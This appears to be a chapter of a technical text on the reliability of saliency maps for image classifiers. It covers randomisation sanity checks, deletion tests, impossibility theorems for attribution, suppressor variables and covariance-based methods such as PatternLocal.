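An edge detector is a program that marks sharp changes of brightness in a picture, without using a classifier or training data. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) noticed in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that its output looks strikingly like some saliency maps. A person who judges maps by eye could therefore accept one that contains no information about the classifier.

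Adebayo and colleagues tested maps by replacing the network's parameters, which hold everything it has learned, with random numbers. If the map for the same photograph stays the same, it can't have depended on the training. They randomised Inception v3, a network trained on the ImageNet collection of photographs, in 17 steps from the output back towards the pixels. They also randomised single layers while leaving the rest alone, and repeated the tests on smaller networks for handwritten digits (MNIST) and pictures of clothes (Fashion-MNIST).

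The input gradient and Grad-CAM passed, because their maps changed. Guided backpropagation failed, because its maps hardly changed even when every layer was random. It is a variant of the input gradient that discards negative values at every ReLU on the way back to the pixels, which gives cleaner pictures. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies a Grad-CAM map by a guided backpropagation map, also failed. Selvaraju and colleagues had proposed it to make the tiger cat's stripes stand out, but the crisp stripes in such a picture may come more from the photograph than from the classifier.

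Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. After Adebayo and colleagues randomised several blocks of Inception v3, the outline of a bird was still visible in the map, and the ranking of pixels by absolute value stayed similar. But when they took the signs into account, the correlation with the original map fell to about zero almost as soon as they randomised the top layers. The bird remains visible because the method multiplies each gradient by the pixel's difference from the reference. With a black reference, that difference is the pixel's brightness, so the image appears in the map whatever the gradients are. Displaying only the absolute values removes the signs, which are the part of the map that responded to the test.

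Even a plain gradient can trace edges in a network that has learned nothing. Adebayo and colleagues worked this out for a network that slides one 3 × 3 filter $w$ over a grey image, applies ReLU and adds up the results. The gradient at a pixel is

$$\frac{\partial l}{\partial x_{ij}}=\sum_{k=-1}^{1}\sum_{m=-1}^{1}a_{i+k,\,j+m}\,w_{km}$$

where $a$ is 1 at positions where the filter gave a positive response and 0 elsewhere. Across a uniform patch of sky the filter responds in the same way everywhere, so the gradient is constant. At the edge of a wing the pattern of responses changes, and the gradient changes with it. The edge appears in the map although nobody trained the filter to find wings.

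The researchers also trained networks on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST images with shuffled labels, until the networks had memorised more than 95% of those labels. On new images these networks did no better than chance. Their input gradient and SmoothGrad maps differed substantially from those of a properly trained network, and their Grad-CAM maps were more broken up. But guided backpropagation still gave positive importance to most of a handwritten 0, and integrated gradients still showed the digit, although the signs of the importance values changed. Someone looking at either of these maps could easily believe that the network had recognised a 0 by its shape.

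### Objections to the randomisation test

Adebayo and colleagues concluded that methods that fail the test can't help with tasks that depend on the model, such as debugging. Many other researchers then used the test to accept or reject methods, and several of them later found problems with it.

One problem is the choice of images. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, point out that an MNIST image contains only a digit on a black background. A random network already responds more to the strokes than to the background, so its map may well cover the digit, as the correct map for a trained network does. The two maps then match because of the image rather than the attribution method. ImageNet photographs, which often show one object in the middle of the frame, may have a milder form of this problem.

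Yona and Greenfeld therefore designed tasks in which the important region is not simply the most conspicuous one. For one task, they erased the bottom half of some MNIST digits and trained a network to tell these from whole digits. This time guided backpropagation gave clearly different maps for the trained network and a random one. They conclude that its earlier failure was at least partly due to the tasks, and that the test may be too weak to separate methods, since both the input gradient and guided backpropagation pass it on suitable tasks.

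This refutes the claim that guided backpropagation ignores the model altogether, but it is less reassuring for anyone who wants to use the method on ordinary photographs. If a trained and a random network produce the same map for a photograph, the map shows little about the training, whether the cause is the method or the photograph.

Another problem is how to measure whether two maps are similar. One of the measures that Adebayo and colleagues used is the structural similarity index, or SSIM, which compares matching patches of two maps $A$ and $B$:

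$$\mathrm{SSIM}(A,B)=\frac{2\,m_A m_B+k_1}{m_A^2+m_B^2+k_1}\cdot\frac{2\,\mathrm{cov}(A,B)+k_2}{\mathrm{var}(A)+\mathrm{var}(B)+k_2}$$

Here $m$ is a patch's average, var its variance, cov the covariance between the two patches, and $k_1$ and $k_2$ are constants. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, consider what happens if both maps are random noise. The covariance is then 0, so the second fraction becomes very small and the maps count as almost completely different on the index. A method that produced only noise would therefore pass the test with a top score. Gradients in deep ReLU networks behave rather like noise, which may partly explain why the input gradient did so well.

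Grad-CAM, by contrast, passed because of other comparisons, despite high SSIM scores. On Inception v3, the scores between its maps before and after randomisation were among the highest of any method, close to those of the two methods that failed. Its maps are smooth blobs, and SSIM can rate two smooth blobs as similar even when they rank the regions differently.

Binder and colleagues also argue that a faithful map should stay partly the same. Suppose the lower layers of a network don't respond to the smooth surface of a lake. Layers further up have no information about the lake, whether they are trained or random, so a faithful map should leave it blank in both cases. Many networks also have skip connections, which carry a layer's input past the layer unchanged. Close to a given image, one can then write the output roughly as

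$$\hat f(x;\theta)=A(x;\theta)+B(x)$$

where $\theta$ stands for the randomised parameters. Only $A$ depends on them. When Binder and colleagues randomised one layer of ResNet-34, a network of this type, the scores for its 1,000 classes remained strongly correlated with the original scores. A map that changed completely would have misrepresented what happened to the network.

They still accept that a map should depend on the model, but they advise using the test only to check whether the map responds at all, not to rank the methods that pass. That seems right to me for tests that randomise only some of the layers. But their argument depends on the lower layers keeping their trained weights, so it doesn't readily explain why guided backpropagation hardly changed after Adebayo and colleagues had randomised every layer.

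Hedström et al. (2023), in *Sanity Checks Revisited*, tried to repair the test instead. One of their versions averages each method's maps over several slightly altered copies of the image before comparing them, which reduces the advantage of noise. The other randomises the whole network and, rather than comparing maps, measures how much more complex the map becomes, using entropy (how disordered the numbers are). They report that both versions give more reliable results, but the entropy version assumes that an untrained network should have a messier map. *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2024) covers the same two repairs in more detail.

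Researchers still use the original test. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied it to a new kind of vision transformer and found more similarity using Pearson correlation than using rank correlation, so the result still depends on the choice of measure.

### Deleting what the map marks

A deletion test removes the pixels that a map ranks highest and records how far the class score falls. If the map is faithful, the score should fall quickly. Elisha and colleagues compared contrastive maps with a test of this kind.

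Binder and colleagues ran a deletion test on 1,000 ImageNet photographs and three networks. In each photograph, they replaced the 30 regions with the highest average importance, one by one, with the same regions from a blurred copy. Guided backpropagation did substantially better than the input gradient and integrated gradients, which almost reverses the result of the randomisation test. Several versions of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the class score back through the network and divides it up at each layer, also did better. Binder and several of his co-authors invented LRP, though not guided backpropagation, so the LRP result calls for some caution.

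The usual objection to deletion tests is that the altered images are unlike anything in the training data. A photograph with black squares in it has hard corners and large dark areas that no training image had. If the score for "dog" falls, the cause may be the loss of evidence for a dog or the unfamiliar squares themselves. Binder and colleagues acknowledge this and add that different ways of deleting a region give different measurements. Their blurred patches keep the original colours, so the altered images differ less from the training data, but the evidence remains if the classifier was relying on colour.

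Deletion tests are also unreliable when an image contains the same evidence twice. For the classifier that needs only one of the zebra's two striped patches, integrated gradients correctly gives each patch half the credit. Deleting the neck leaves the score at 1 because the flank is still there, so a test that stopped at this point would wrongly count against the map. The score drops to 0 only when the flank is deleted as well.

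One way to address the problem of strange images is a procedure called ROAR ("remove and retrain"). Researchers delete the highest-ranked pixels from every training and test image, train a new network on the altered images, and measure how much accuracy it loses. Because the new network was trained on images with gaps, the gaps in the test images are no longer unfamiliar. If accuracy falls further than it does after random deletions, the deleted pixels held information that the network needed.

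When researchers delete the pixels that a map marks and then retrain, they test a different network from the one the map explains. Suppose the original classifier relied only on the stripes on zebras' necks, and the map showed this correctly. After the researchers delete the necks, a new network can learn to use the flanks and lose no accuracy. The result would count against the map even though the map was right. Retraining measures whether the marked pixels carry information that the rest of the image lacks, which depends on the data as much as on the classifier. The gaps can also reveal the class, since a zebra-shaped hole is still good evidence of a zebra.

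### Tasks with a known answer

A ground-truth test avoids some of these difficulties because the experimenter builds the data and knows which features matter. To build the benchmark BAM, researchers pasted objects onto photographs of scenes so they could train one classifier to name the object and another to name the scene. FunnyBirds uses computer-generated birds whose parts researchers can remove one at a time without leaving a hole in the picture.

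Yona and Greenfeld built small tests similar to BAM. They drew a rectangle or an empty circle on some MNIST images and trained two networks, one to identify the digit and the other to identify the added shape. Both networks were 99% accurate. In the published examples, both the input gradient and guided backpropagation marked the digit for the first network and the added shape for the second.

They then paired each picture from one group (such as an espresso) with a picture from another (such as a baboon), in random positions. The correct label always came from the first group. A network's maps covered both halves before it was trained on the pairs, but only the espresso afterwards.

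This is good evidence in favor of the maps. Two simple methods, including one that had failed the randomisation test, correctly identified the features the classifier used in cases where the experimenters already knew them. But the evidence is limited. Yona and Greenfeld judged the maps by eye and gave no scores, and the objects were large and well apart. The network for the photographs was also only about 77% accurate, so it can't always have used the espresso in the right way.

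Knowing how the data were built doesn't always tell us which features the network uses, either, because the network may rely on a suppressor. This is an input that carries no information about the class but helps cancel noise in another input.

### Why some maps cannot beat guessing

A user might want to work out from a map how the classifier would behave if one feature changed. For example, would brightening a pixel raise or lower the score, and would changing the watermark on an X-ray affect the score at all? *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that, for a family of methods that includes SHAP and integrated gradients, no way of reading the map is guaranteed to answer such questions better than guessing.

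Let $f$ be the classifier's score and $x$ the image, with $x_j$ for the value of its feature $j$, which here means a single input number. The reference $\mu$ can be one image or a whole distribution of images. The method gives feature $j$ the number $\Phi_j(f,\mu,x)$. Completeness is the same property that integrated gradients has, with the score of a single reference image replaced by an average over $\mu$:

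$$\sum_j\Phi_j(f,\mu,x)=f(x)-\mathbb{E}_{X\sim\mu}f(X)$$

A method is linear if features that don't interact get separate treatment. When the score is a sum of terms, one for each feature, each feature must get the number that it would have got if its term were the whole model:

$$f(x)=\sum_j f_j(x_j)\quad\Rightarrow\quad\Phi_j(f,\mu,x)=\Phi(f_j,\mu_j,x_j)$$

Both properties sound desirable, but a model with a single pixel is enough to show the trouble they cause. Let the pixel's brightness run from 0 to 1, let the reference be black, and let the pixel in the image have a brightness of 0.8. Completeness then leaves the method no choice, because the pixel's number has to be $f(0.8)-f(0)$. Here are four models that all start from a score of 0 at black:

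| How the score changes as the pixel gets brighter | Score at 0.8 | Number in the map | Effect of brightening the pixel slightly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises steadily | 0.5 | 0.5 | Score rises |
| Rises to 1 at 0.4, then falls | 0.5 | 0.5 | Score falls |
| Rises to 0.5 at 0.4, then stays level | 0.5 | 0.5 | No change |
| Rises to 1 at 0.4, then falls faster | 0 | 0 | Score falls |

A user who sees 0.5 can't tell whether brightening the pixel would raise the score, lower it or do nothing. A user who sees 0 might conclude that the pixel makes no difference, although in the last model the score is falling steeply. The map's values come from comparing the image with a distant reference, so they don't show how small changes to the image would affect the score, which is what the user wants to know.

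The same argument applies to images with many pixels if the method is linear. When only pixel $j$ affects the score, a linear method must give that pixel the same number as in the one-pixel model. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that a model can combine any behaviour near the image with any number in the map.

The theorem follows quickly. Let $\mathcal{F}_0$ be the models that behave in one way near the image (the score rises, say) and $\mathcal{F}_1$ the models that behave in another (the score falls). The user has some rule $h$ that takes the map and gives the probability of answering "it falls". The quality of the rule depends on how well it does in the worst case for each group:

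$$\mathrm{Spec}(h)=\inf_{f\in\mathcal{F}_0}\big[1-h(\Phi(f,\mu,x))\big],\qquad \mathrm{Sens}(h)=\inf_{f\in\mathcal{F}_1}h(\Phi(f,\mu,x))$$

Some model in $\mathcal{F}_0$ and some model in $\mathcal{F}_1$ have the same map. The user must treat them alike and answer "it falls" with the same probability $t$ for both. So Spec is at most $1-t$ and Sens is at most $t$, which gives

$$\mathrm{Spec}(h)\le 1-\mathrm{Sens}(h)$$

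Tossing a coin scores 0.5 on each. Always answering "it falls" scores 0 on the first and 1 on the second. No rule for reading the map is guaranteed to do better than these.

The result depends on two assumptions. First, the reference must differ enough from the image at the feature in question. A black reference fails this condition for a pixel that is already black. Second, the set of possible models must include functions made of a few straight pieces, like those in the table. ReLU networks of moderate size can represent such functions.

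The definition of a good rule matters at least as much, because a rule has to work for every model in the set, including ones that training might never produce. The theorem therefore establishes that a map comes with no guarantee, but not how often maps mislead in practice. Bilodeau and colleagues calculated this frequency for a very simple family of one-variable models, $ax^n-x$ with $a$ drawn at random. Under the conditions they set, the sign of the attribution gave the wrong direction between 25% and 50% of the time.

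They also tested real networks, training ten on each of three image collections (MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, which has small colour photographs). For 20 test images and a sample of 10 pixels, they tried to predict from the maps which direction of change in a pixel would raise the score and which pixels had an unusually large effect. To find the true answers, they raised and lowered each pixel's value by up to 10% of its range and ran the network on the results. Predictions from SHAP and integrated gradients were close to chance. Predictions from the input gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME, which the theorem doesn't cover, were also close to chance. On tables of data about things like wine and credit applications, these three simpler methods sometimes did much better than chance.

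The image results are less damaging to saliency maps than they sound. People read heat maps by region, and hardly anyone wants to know about a single pixel. LIME normally works on superpixels, but in this experiment it worked on small random changes to pixel values. Many of the effects were also tiny. When the researchers tried even smaller changes, the output didn't change within the computer's precision. However, the theorem also applies to groups of features, so reading a SHAP map by region doesn't restore the guarantee.

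### What escapes the theorem

For a linear model, most attribution methods recover the behaviour exactly. For any model with a gradient at the given input, the input gradient also reliably describes how the score responds to small enough changes in that input, because that is what a gradient measures. The theorem doesn't cover Grad-CAM, because Grad-CAM's values don't have to add up to the score, but this doesn't guarantee that Grad-CAM is reliable.

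The most general escape is to skip the map and run the classifier. To find out whether a feature matters, change it in several random ways and see whether the score ever moves by more than some threshold $\varepsilon$. If the feature can change by up to $\delta$, and the score can't change more than $L$ times as fast as the feature, then Bilodeau and colleagues show that $n$ runs give

$$\mathrm{Spec}=1,\qquad \mathrm{Sens}=1-\Big(1-\frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\Big)^n$$

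With $L=1$, a 5% change in the feature and a threshold of 1%, five runs are enough for a sensitivity of 92%. The number of runs needed rises steeply when several features can change together. For a watermark of ten pixels, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that a sensitivity above 90% requires roughly 20,000 runs.

Occlusion already works somewhat like this, so it directly shows what covering a particular patch does. But the user must know what to test. Someone who suspects the watermark can alter it and look at the score. Without a suspicion, the user has thousands of regions to choose from. A map can still suggest which region to try first, even if it can't establish whether the classifier uses it.

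### Different methods and different models

Saliency methods can disagree a good deal about the same images. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026) used the Gini index to measure how concentrated maps were. The index is 0 when importance is spread evenly over the pixels and approaches 1 when a few pixels have nearly all of it. For one network and 1,000 pictures of clothes, the average was 0.54 for the input gradient and 0.77 for integrated gradients. On CIFAR-10, the averages were 0.49 and 0.61. Part of the gap for the clothes is probably due to their black backgrounds, because integrated gradients gives black pixels 0 importance when the reference is black.

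Equally accurate models can also rely on different features. Suppose every zebra in the training photographs has stripes on both its neck and its flank. One network may learn to rely on the neck and another on the flank, and both will classify the photographs correctly. Faithful maps of the two networks would therefore have to differ. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when features are correlated, no ranking of them can be faithful, complete and stable across equally good models. Its worked cases are tree ensembles and other models common for tabular data, but the zebra example gives a reason to expect the same problem in images.

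Re Depaolini and Hasson (2026), in *Non-Identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks*, studied vision networks using 1,367 AI-generated pictures that people had rated for how authentic they looked. They took six pretrained networks of different designs and trained small additional layers to predict the ratings from each network's internal descriptions of the pictures. They then made maps with Grad-CAM, LIME and occlusion with patches of several sizes.

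Several of the networks predicted the ratings about equally well. The correlation with the human ratings was 0.63 for DenseNet161 and 0.62 for a network trained by a method called Barlow Twins. The raters' inconsistency limited the possible correlation to about 0.82. However, maps from different designs generally agreed only weakly. Retraining the same design usually gave similar maps, but this is weaker evidence of stability than it seems, because the researchers retrained only the small added layers and left the rest of each network fixed. The networks also predicted a rating rather than a class, which changes the number that the map explains but not how the methods work.

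Maps that agree only weakly may each be accurate about their own network, since the networks may reach similar predictions in different ways. But weak agreement counts against reading a map as a description of what makes a picture look authentic or what makes a bird a marsh wren. If another network could perform as well with a different map, the map is at best evidence about one network.

Training can also change how convincing a map looks. Bhusal and colleagues compared ordinary networks with networks that had undergone adversarial training, in which the training images include small alterations designed to fool the network. On the pictures of clothes, adversarial training raised the Gini index of the input gradient from 0.54 to 0.74, so the maps became much cleaner. But the maps also became less stable relative to the network's output, so they could change even when the prediction stayed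 the same and the scores barely moved. Accuracy on unaltered images fell from 89.9% to 79.9%. The attribution method was the same throughout, so the maps were cleaner because the network had changed, not because the explanation method was better.

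## Does the map show why the classifier learned those features?

The standard attribution methods work from a finished network, so two networks with the same parameters produce the same map for the same photograph, even if they were trained differently. A map that colours a marsh wren's pale stripe therefore can't show whether the stripe was the most reliable clue in the training photographs or just the easiest to learn, or whether the beak would have worked as well. SHAP is a partial exception because the images it uses to fill gaps may come from the training set, but it ignores their labels, so it can't show which features went with which class.

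Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026) argue in *Explainable AI needs formalization* that this gap undermines most uses people have for attribution methods. Their main example has only two inputs, so readers can check it by hand.

### A pixel that carries only noise

Think of an image with two pixels that belongs to one of two equally common classes, +1 and −1. Pixel 1 carries the class signal $z$ plus some noise. Pixel 2 carries nothing but noise:

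$$x_1=z+n_1,\qquad x_2=n_2,\qquad z=\pm1$$

Suppose $n_1$ has a variance of 0.8, $n_2$ has a variance of 0.5, and the correlation between them is 0.8, as might happen if the same uneven lighting fell on both pixels. Pixel 2's values have the same distribution in both classes, so a guess based on pixel 2 alone would be right half the time.

But pixel 2 is useful to a classifier that also has pixel 1. A high value in pixel 2 suggests that the noise in pixel 1 is high too, and the classifier can subtract it. The best estimate of $n_1$ from pixel 2 is $0.8\sqrt{0.8/0.5}\;x_2\approx1.01\,x_2$, so the best classifier takes the sign of $x_1-1.01\,x_2$. Scaled so that the squares of the weights add up to 1, its score is

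$$f(x)=0.70\,x_1-0.71\,x_2$$

Pixel 2 is a suppressor. The subtraction cuts the noise variance from 0.8 to about 0.29, which raises the accuracy from about 87% with pixel 1 alone to about 97% with both pixels.

In an image of class +1, the noise might be −1.2 in pixel 1 and −1.1 in pixel 2. Pixel 1 then has the value −0.2, which points to the wrong class. The classifier computes $0.70\times(-0.2)-0.71\times(-1.1)\approx0.64$, which is positive, so it classifies the image correctly.

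The input gradient has absolute values of 0.70 and 0.71 for this image and every other image, so the two pixels look equally important. Integrated gradients with an all-zero reference gives −0.14 to pixel 1 and 0.78 to pixel 2. SHAP gives the same values when it replaces missing pixels with their values in the average image. On both of these maps, pixel 1 counts slightly against the correct answer, although it is the only pixel with any information about the class.

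*Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) derives the general formulas for this family of two-pixel problems. The gradient, SHAP, LIME and integrated gradients all give pixel 2 a nonzero number when the noise is correlated. (The printed formula for integrated gradients has squared pixel values, which don't follow from the method's definition, but the correct formula leads to the same conclusion.) A version of SHAP that accounts for the correlation between the pixels doesn't solve the problem either. Keeping only the top-ranked features wouldn't help, because with other settings the suppressor's weight can be more than twice that of the informative pixel. The analysis doesn't cover Grad-CAM.

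Different data could have produced the same classifier. Suppose that pixel 2 does carry the class signal, but with its sign reversed, so that $x_2=-z+n_2$, and that the noise in the two pixels is independent and almost equal in size. The best classifier again subtracts pixel 2 from pixel 1, now because both pixels are evidence, and with the right variances it has exactly the same weights. Every map is the same as before, since neither the network nor the image has changed, but the network learned to use pixel 2 for a different reason.

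### The statistical association property

Haufe and colleagues propose a minimum standard for attribution methods, which they call the statistical association property. If a method marks a feature as important, the feature must be statistically associated with the true class $y$:

$$\text{the method marks }x_j\text{ as important}\;\Rightarrow\;x_j\not\perp y$$

The symbol $\not\perp$ means "is not independent of". Knowing a marked feature's value must therefore change the odds of at least one class. The condition is necessary but not sufficient, so a method may leave some associated features unmarked. The maps of the first two-pixel problem violate it because they mark pixel 2.

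Haufe and colleagues think that people rely on this property without realising it. A doctor who sees colour on tissue unrelated to cancer may reject a classifier that works well. A scientist may mistake the same colour for a new sign of the disease. They suggest that suppressors in ordinary photographs could include the lighting, the weather, or an object that partly hides the one to be classified.

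How often this happens is unclear. In simulations, Wilming, Budding and colleagues found that various methods failed to reject suppressors (*Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*, 2021). But they wrote that the effect in practice is hard to estimate and may vary a lot between applications.

Another problem with the property is that it considers one feature at a time. For example, if the class is +1 when two pixels have the same sign and −1 when their signs differ, the two pixels together determine the class, but neither is informative alone. Taken literally, the property doesn't allow a method to mark either pixel. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues acknowledge that their definition considers features individually, and that researchers still need a clear definition of importance for features that interact.

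### Is the map wrong?

Marking pixel 2 would not count as a mistake in a deletion test. Wilming and colleagues analysed a simple version of the test, which deletes a pixel by setting its weight to 0 and measures the increase in the average squared error. With the numbers above, the error is 0.23 before any deletion, 0.48 without pixel 2 and 1.25 without pixel 1. Because deleting pixel 2 increases the error, a map scores better if it marks that pixel than if it leaves it blank.

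One could reply that the test is right, because the classifier does use pixel 2, and anyone who wants to know what its answers depend on should be told so. Suppose a hospital replaces its scanner, and the noise in the two pixels is no longer correlated in the new images. The classifier still subtracts pixel 2, which now only adds noise, so its accuracy falls to about 81%, below the 87% it could have reached with pixel 1 alone. A developer whose map left pixel 2 blank would have had no warning of this.

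This reply seems correct but incomplete. The map is accurate about the model, but it misleads people who read it as a statement about the world, such as "this part of the image shows signs of the disease". Haufe and colleagues accept part of this. They contrast a developer who wants to know which inputs the model uses, so as to drop the others, with a doctor who wants to be sure that a model doesn't rely on something biologically irrelevant. They say that no single explanation can meet both needs.

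They also question what it means to "use" a feature. In their second example, pixel 1 equals the class signal minus pixel 2, so the best classifier adds the two pixels and recovers the signal exactly. If something in the world makes pixel 2 brighter, pixel 1 gets darker by the same amount, and the score doesn't change. The score does change if someone edits pixel 2 alone, as deletion tests and many attribution methods do. Whether the classifier uses pixel 2 therefore depends partly on which changes one considers.

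### A watermark as clue, noise or novelty

In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) tested whether saliency maps reflect the role that a feature played in training. They made three versions of a collection of 4,800 cat photographs and 4,800 dog photographs. In the first, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had a translucent watermark in a fixed position, so the watermark was a clue to the class. In the second, half of each class had the watermark, so it was noise. The third had no watermarks. The researchers trained convolutional networks on each version and tested every network on all three.

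Each score below is the percentage of random pairs of photographs, one from each of two classes, that a network would rank correctly. Guessing would score 50.

| Watermark in the training photographs | Tested with watermark as clue | Tested with watermark as noise | Tested without watermarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clue to the class | 92.3 | 79.0 | 86.3 |
| Noise | 88.7 | 88.6 | 89.2 |
| Absent | 84.7 | 87.1 | 89.8 |

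The first network's score dropped by 13 points when the watermark stopped being informative, so that network had learned to rely on the watermark. The second network's score hardly depended on the watermark.

Clark and colleagues then made maps of the same test photographs with and without the watermark, using five attribution methods: integrated gradients, a gradient-based form of SHAP, two versions of LRP, and deconvolution, an older method related to guided backpropagation. For each map, they divided the average importance inside the watermark's area by the average over the whole image. The ratio was around 1 without the watermark and around 2 with it, whichever version of the collection the network had been trained on. Across all the networks, the watermark's presence in the test photograph explained 45% to 67% of the variation in the ratio, depending on the method. Whether the watermark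 had been a clue or noise in training explained only 2% or 3% of it.

The maps gave the watermark the most importance for the networks trained without watermarks. Clark and colleagues take this as evidence that the maps mostly respond to whatever stands out in the picture. But the table shows that these networks' scores fell when watermarks appeared, so the watermark probably did disturb what they computed, and a faithful map should mark it. The near-tie between the other two kinds of network is harder to reconcile with faithful maps. The second kind may have learned to subtract the watermark, much as the two-pixel classifier subtracts pixel 2. Even then, someone looking at the maps couldn't tell a network that had learned "watermark means dog" from one that had learned to discount the watermark.

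Other results support the researchers' interpretation more directly. They reversed the coding of brightness, so that 1 stood for black and 0 for white, and trained new networks, which classified the same pictures about as well as the old ones had. But the SHAP variant and one version of LRP now gave the watermark's area less importance when the watermark was there than when it wasn't. Integrated gradients did the same for two of the three kinds of network. A likely reason is that these methods, at their default settings, measure importance against an input of zeros, which now represented a white image instead of a black one.

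A second experiment used photographs of animals and vehicles, with the brightness of the whole picture as the clue. In every method except deconvolution, the importance given to brightness followed the brightness of the test photograph. For these four methods, it differed little between networks that had learned to use brightness as a clue and networks that had not.

The evidence covers one standard type of convolutional network and doesn't include Grad-CAM, LIME or occlusion. The maps also used absolute values, which removed the signs, and the signs might have distinguished the networks better than the magnitudes did.

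### Changing the training data

Unlike the maps, the scores in the table show that the first network relied on the watermark because of the 80–20 split in its training data. The researchers established this by changing the split and training the network again. Other experiments have used the same approach to find out which features networks tend to learn when several would work.

The best-known example is about texture and shape. Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, used software to combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as the outline of a cat with the skin of an elephant. When people's answers matched either the shape or the texture, they matched the shape about 96% of the time. For ResNet-50, trained on ImageNet, the figure was 22%. The researchers then repainted the ImageNet photographs in the styles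 of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer indicated the class, and trained the same type of network on the results. Its answers matched the shape 81% of the time. The two networks had the same design, so the preference for texture must have come largely from the photographs.

Researchers no longer agree on whether these networks prefer texture. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) object that pictures with conflicting cues force the network to choose between them. They instead weakened shape, texture or colour separately and measured how much performance suffered. By this measure, convolutional networks trained on ImageNet relied mainly on local shape, meaning small pieces of outline, and less on texture. Models for medical images depended more on colour, and models for satellite and aerial images more on texture. These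 differences still support the view that the training data strongly influence which feature a network favours.

Data are only part of the reason, because networks also tend to learn simple features over complex ones. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) trained networks on images that joined a handwritten digit to a small photograph of a vehicle. Every image in one class had a 0 and a car, and every image in the other had a 1 and a truck, so either half was enough to identify the class. After training, shuffling the digits among the test images reduced accuracy to about the level of guessing, but shuffling the vehicles barely changed it, so the networks had learned the simpler digit and ignored the vehicle.

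A faithful map of such a network would mark the digit and leave the truck unmarked. The map would be correct, but it wouldn't show that the truck was just as good a clue, or that the network learned to use the digit because it was simpler.

*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) separates two influences on which features a classifier learns: predictivity, which is how reliably a feature indicates the class in the training data, and availability, which is how easily a network can extract the feature from the input. The researchers generated data with two features, one more predictive and the other more available, and measured how much more each model relied on the available feature than its predictivity justified. Linear models showed little of this bias, but adding a single hidden layer was enough to produce it. Making the less predictive feature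 more available also increased the bias in standard image networks.

These experiments suggest a way to find out why a network uses the marsh wren's stripe. One could paint out the stripe in some of the training photographs, or make it fainter in all of them, then train a new network and see whether it uses the beak instead. This takes a lot of time and computation, and it requires access to the training data, which most people who look at a saliency map don't have. It also shows only what a type of network tends to learn from a collection of photographs, while a particular network may have come to use the stripe partly by chance.

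### Can a better method reject suppressors?

Haufe and several of his co-authors have also worked on attribution methods that leave suppressors unmarked. The basic idea, called Pattern, replaces a linear classifier's weights with the covariance between each input and the classifier's output, measured over the training data:

$$a_j=\mathrm{Cov}\big(x_j,f(x)\big)$$

In the first two-pixel problem, the covariance between the pixels is about 0.51 and the variance of pixel 2 is 0.5. Pixel 2 therefore gets $0.70\times0.51-0.71\times0.5\approx0$, which is exactly 0 without rounding. The classifier removes the shared noise, so its output doesn't rise or fall with pixel 2. Pixel 1 gets a positive number.

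Deep networks are not linear, so Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, apply the idea near one image at a time. Their method, PatternLocal, starts with a local linear model such as the one LIME fits. It then takes the training images, gives more weight to those that resemble the image in question, and computes the covariance between each region and the linear model's output $\tilde y$:

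$$a_j=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\Pi}(x_j,\tilde y)}{\mathrm{Var}_{\Pi}(\tilde y)+\lambda}$$

Here $\Pi$ stands for the weighting by resemblance, and $\lambda$ is a constant that keeps the result stable when there are few similar images.

Gjølbye and colleagues tested PatternLocal on XAI-TRIS, a benchmark of 40,000 small images of Tetris-like block shapes on a noisy background. In some versions they smoothed the noise across neighbouring pixels, which turned parts of the background into suppressors. PatternLocal came closer to the true shapes than all the other methods on every harder, non-linear task except the one with shapes that moved and rotated on smoothed noise. On that task it beat the other attribution methods but did no better than two edge detectors, which use no classifier, and sometimes did worse. On brain scans with artificial lesions, where the edges were less clear, PatternLocal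 matched the lesions better than LIME or the edge detectors did in the published examples.

The researchers tuned the settings of every method in this comparison by measuring how close its maps came to the known answer on a separate set of images. Ordinary users, such as a hospital with real scans, don't have a known answer to tune against.

PatternLocal also needs aligned training images that resemble the one being explained. Gjølbye and colleagues say this is realistic for medical images taken from standard angles but may not be for ordinary photographs. If the wren is on the left in one photograph and on the right in the next, the same region contains a bird in one and reeds in the other, so a covariance between that region and the output means very little.

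The weighting by resemblance creates another difficulty. Gjølbye and colleagues show that PatternLocal gives a suppressor exactly 0 in an example with three inputs, but they calculate this using the covariances of the whole data set. If the weighting keeps only images extremely close to the one being explained, the correlation between the inputs nearly disappears within that small neighbourhood. The correction then disappears too, and the result is again proportional to the linear model's weights. The neighbourhood has to be large enough to reveal the shared noise but small enough for a linear model to describe the network.

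Methods based on covariance can also mark a feature that the classifier doesn't use. Suppose two pixels each indicate the class perfectly, and the classifier's score is the value of the first. The second has a weight of 0, so changing it doesn't affect the score. But its value rises and falls with the score across the training images, so both Pattern and PatternLocal would mark it. These methods are less likely to mark features unrelated to the class, but they may mark features that don't affect the classifier's output. Occlusion would therefore be better for finding out whether the network learned the digit or the truck.

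*Correcting misinterpretations of additive models* (Clark, Wilming and colleagues, 2025) introduced PatternGAM, a method for generalised additive models. These models compute their output as a sum of separate curves, one for each input, sometimes with extra terms for pairs of inputs. Clark, Wilming and colleagues explain in slides from March 2026 that PatternGAM measures the covariance between each input's curve and the model's total output, so a steep curve doesn't count as important if it only cancels noise in another input. PatternGAM did significantly better than popular attribution methods on XAI-TRIS. The other tests used one table of criminal justice data and one of hospital records. PatternGAM can't be applied directly to a deep image classifier, because the classifier's score isn't a sum of one curve per pixel. Anyone who wanted to use it would have to train an additive model instead.

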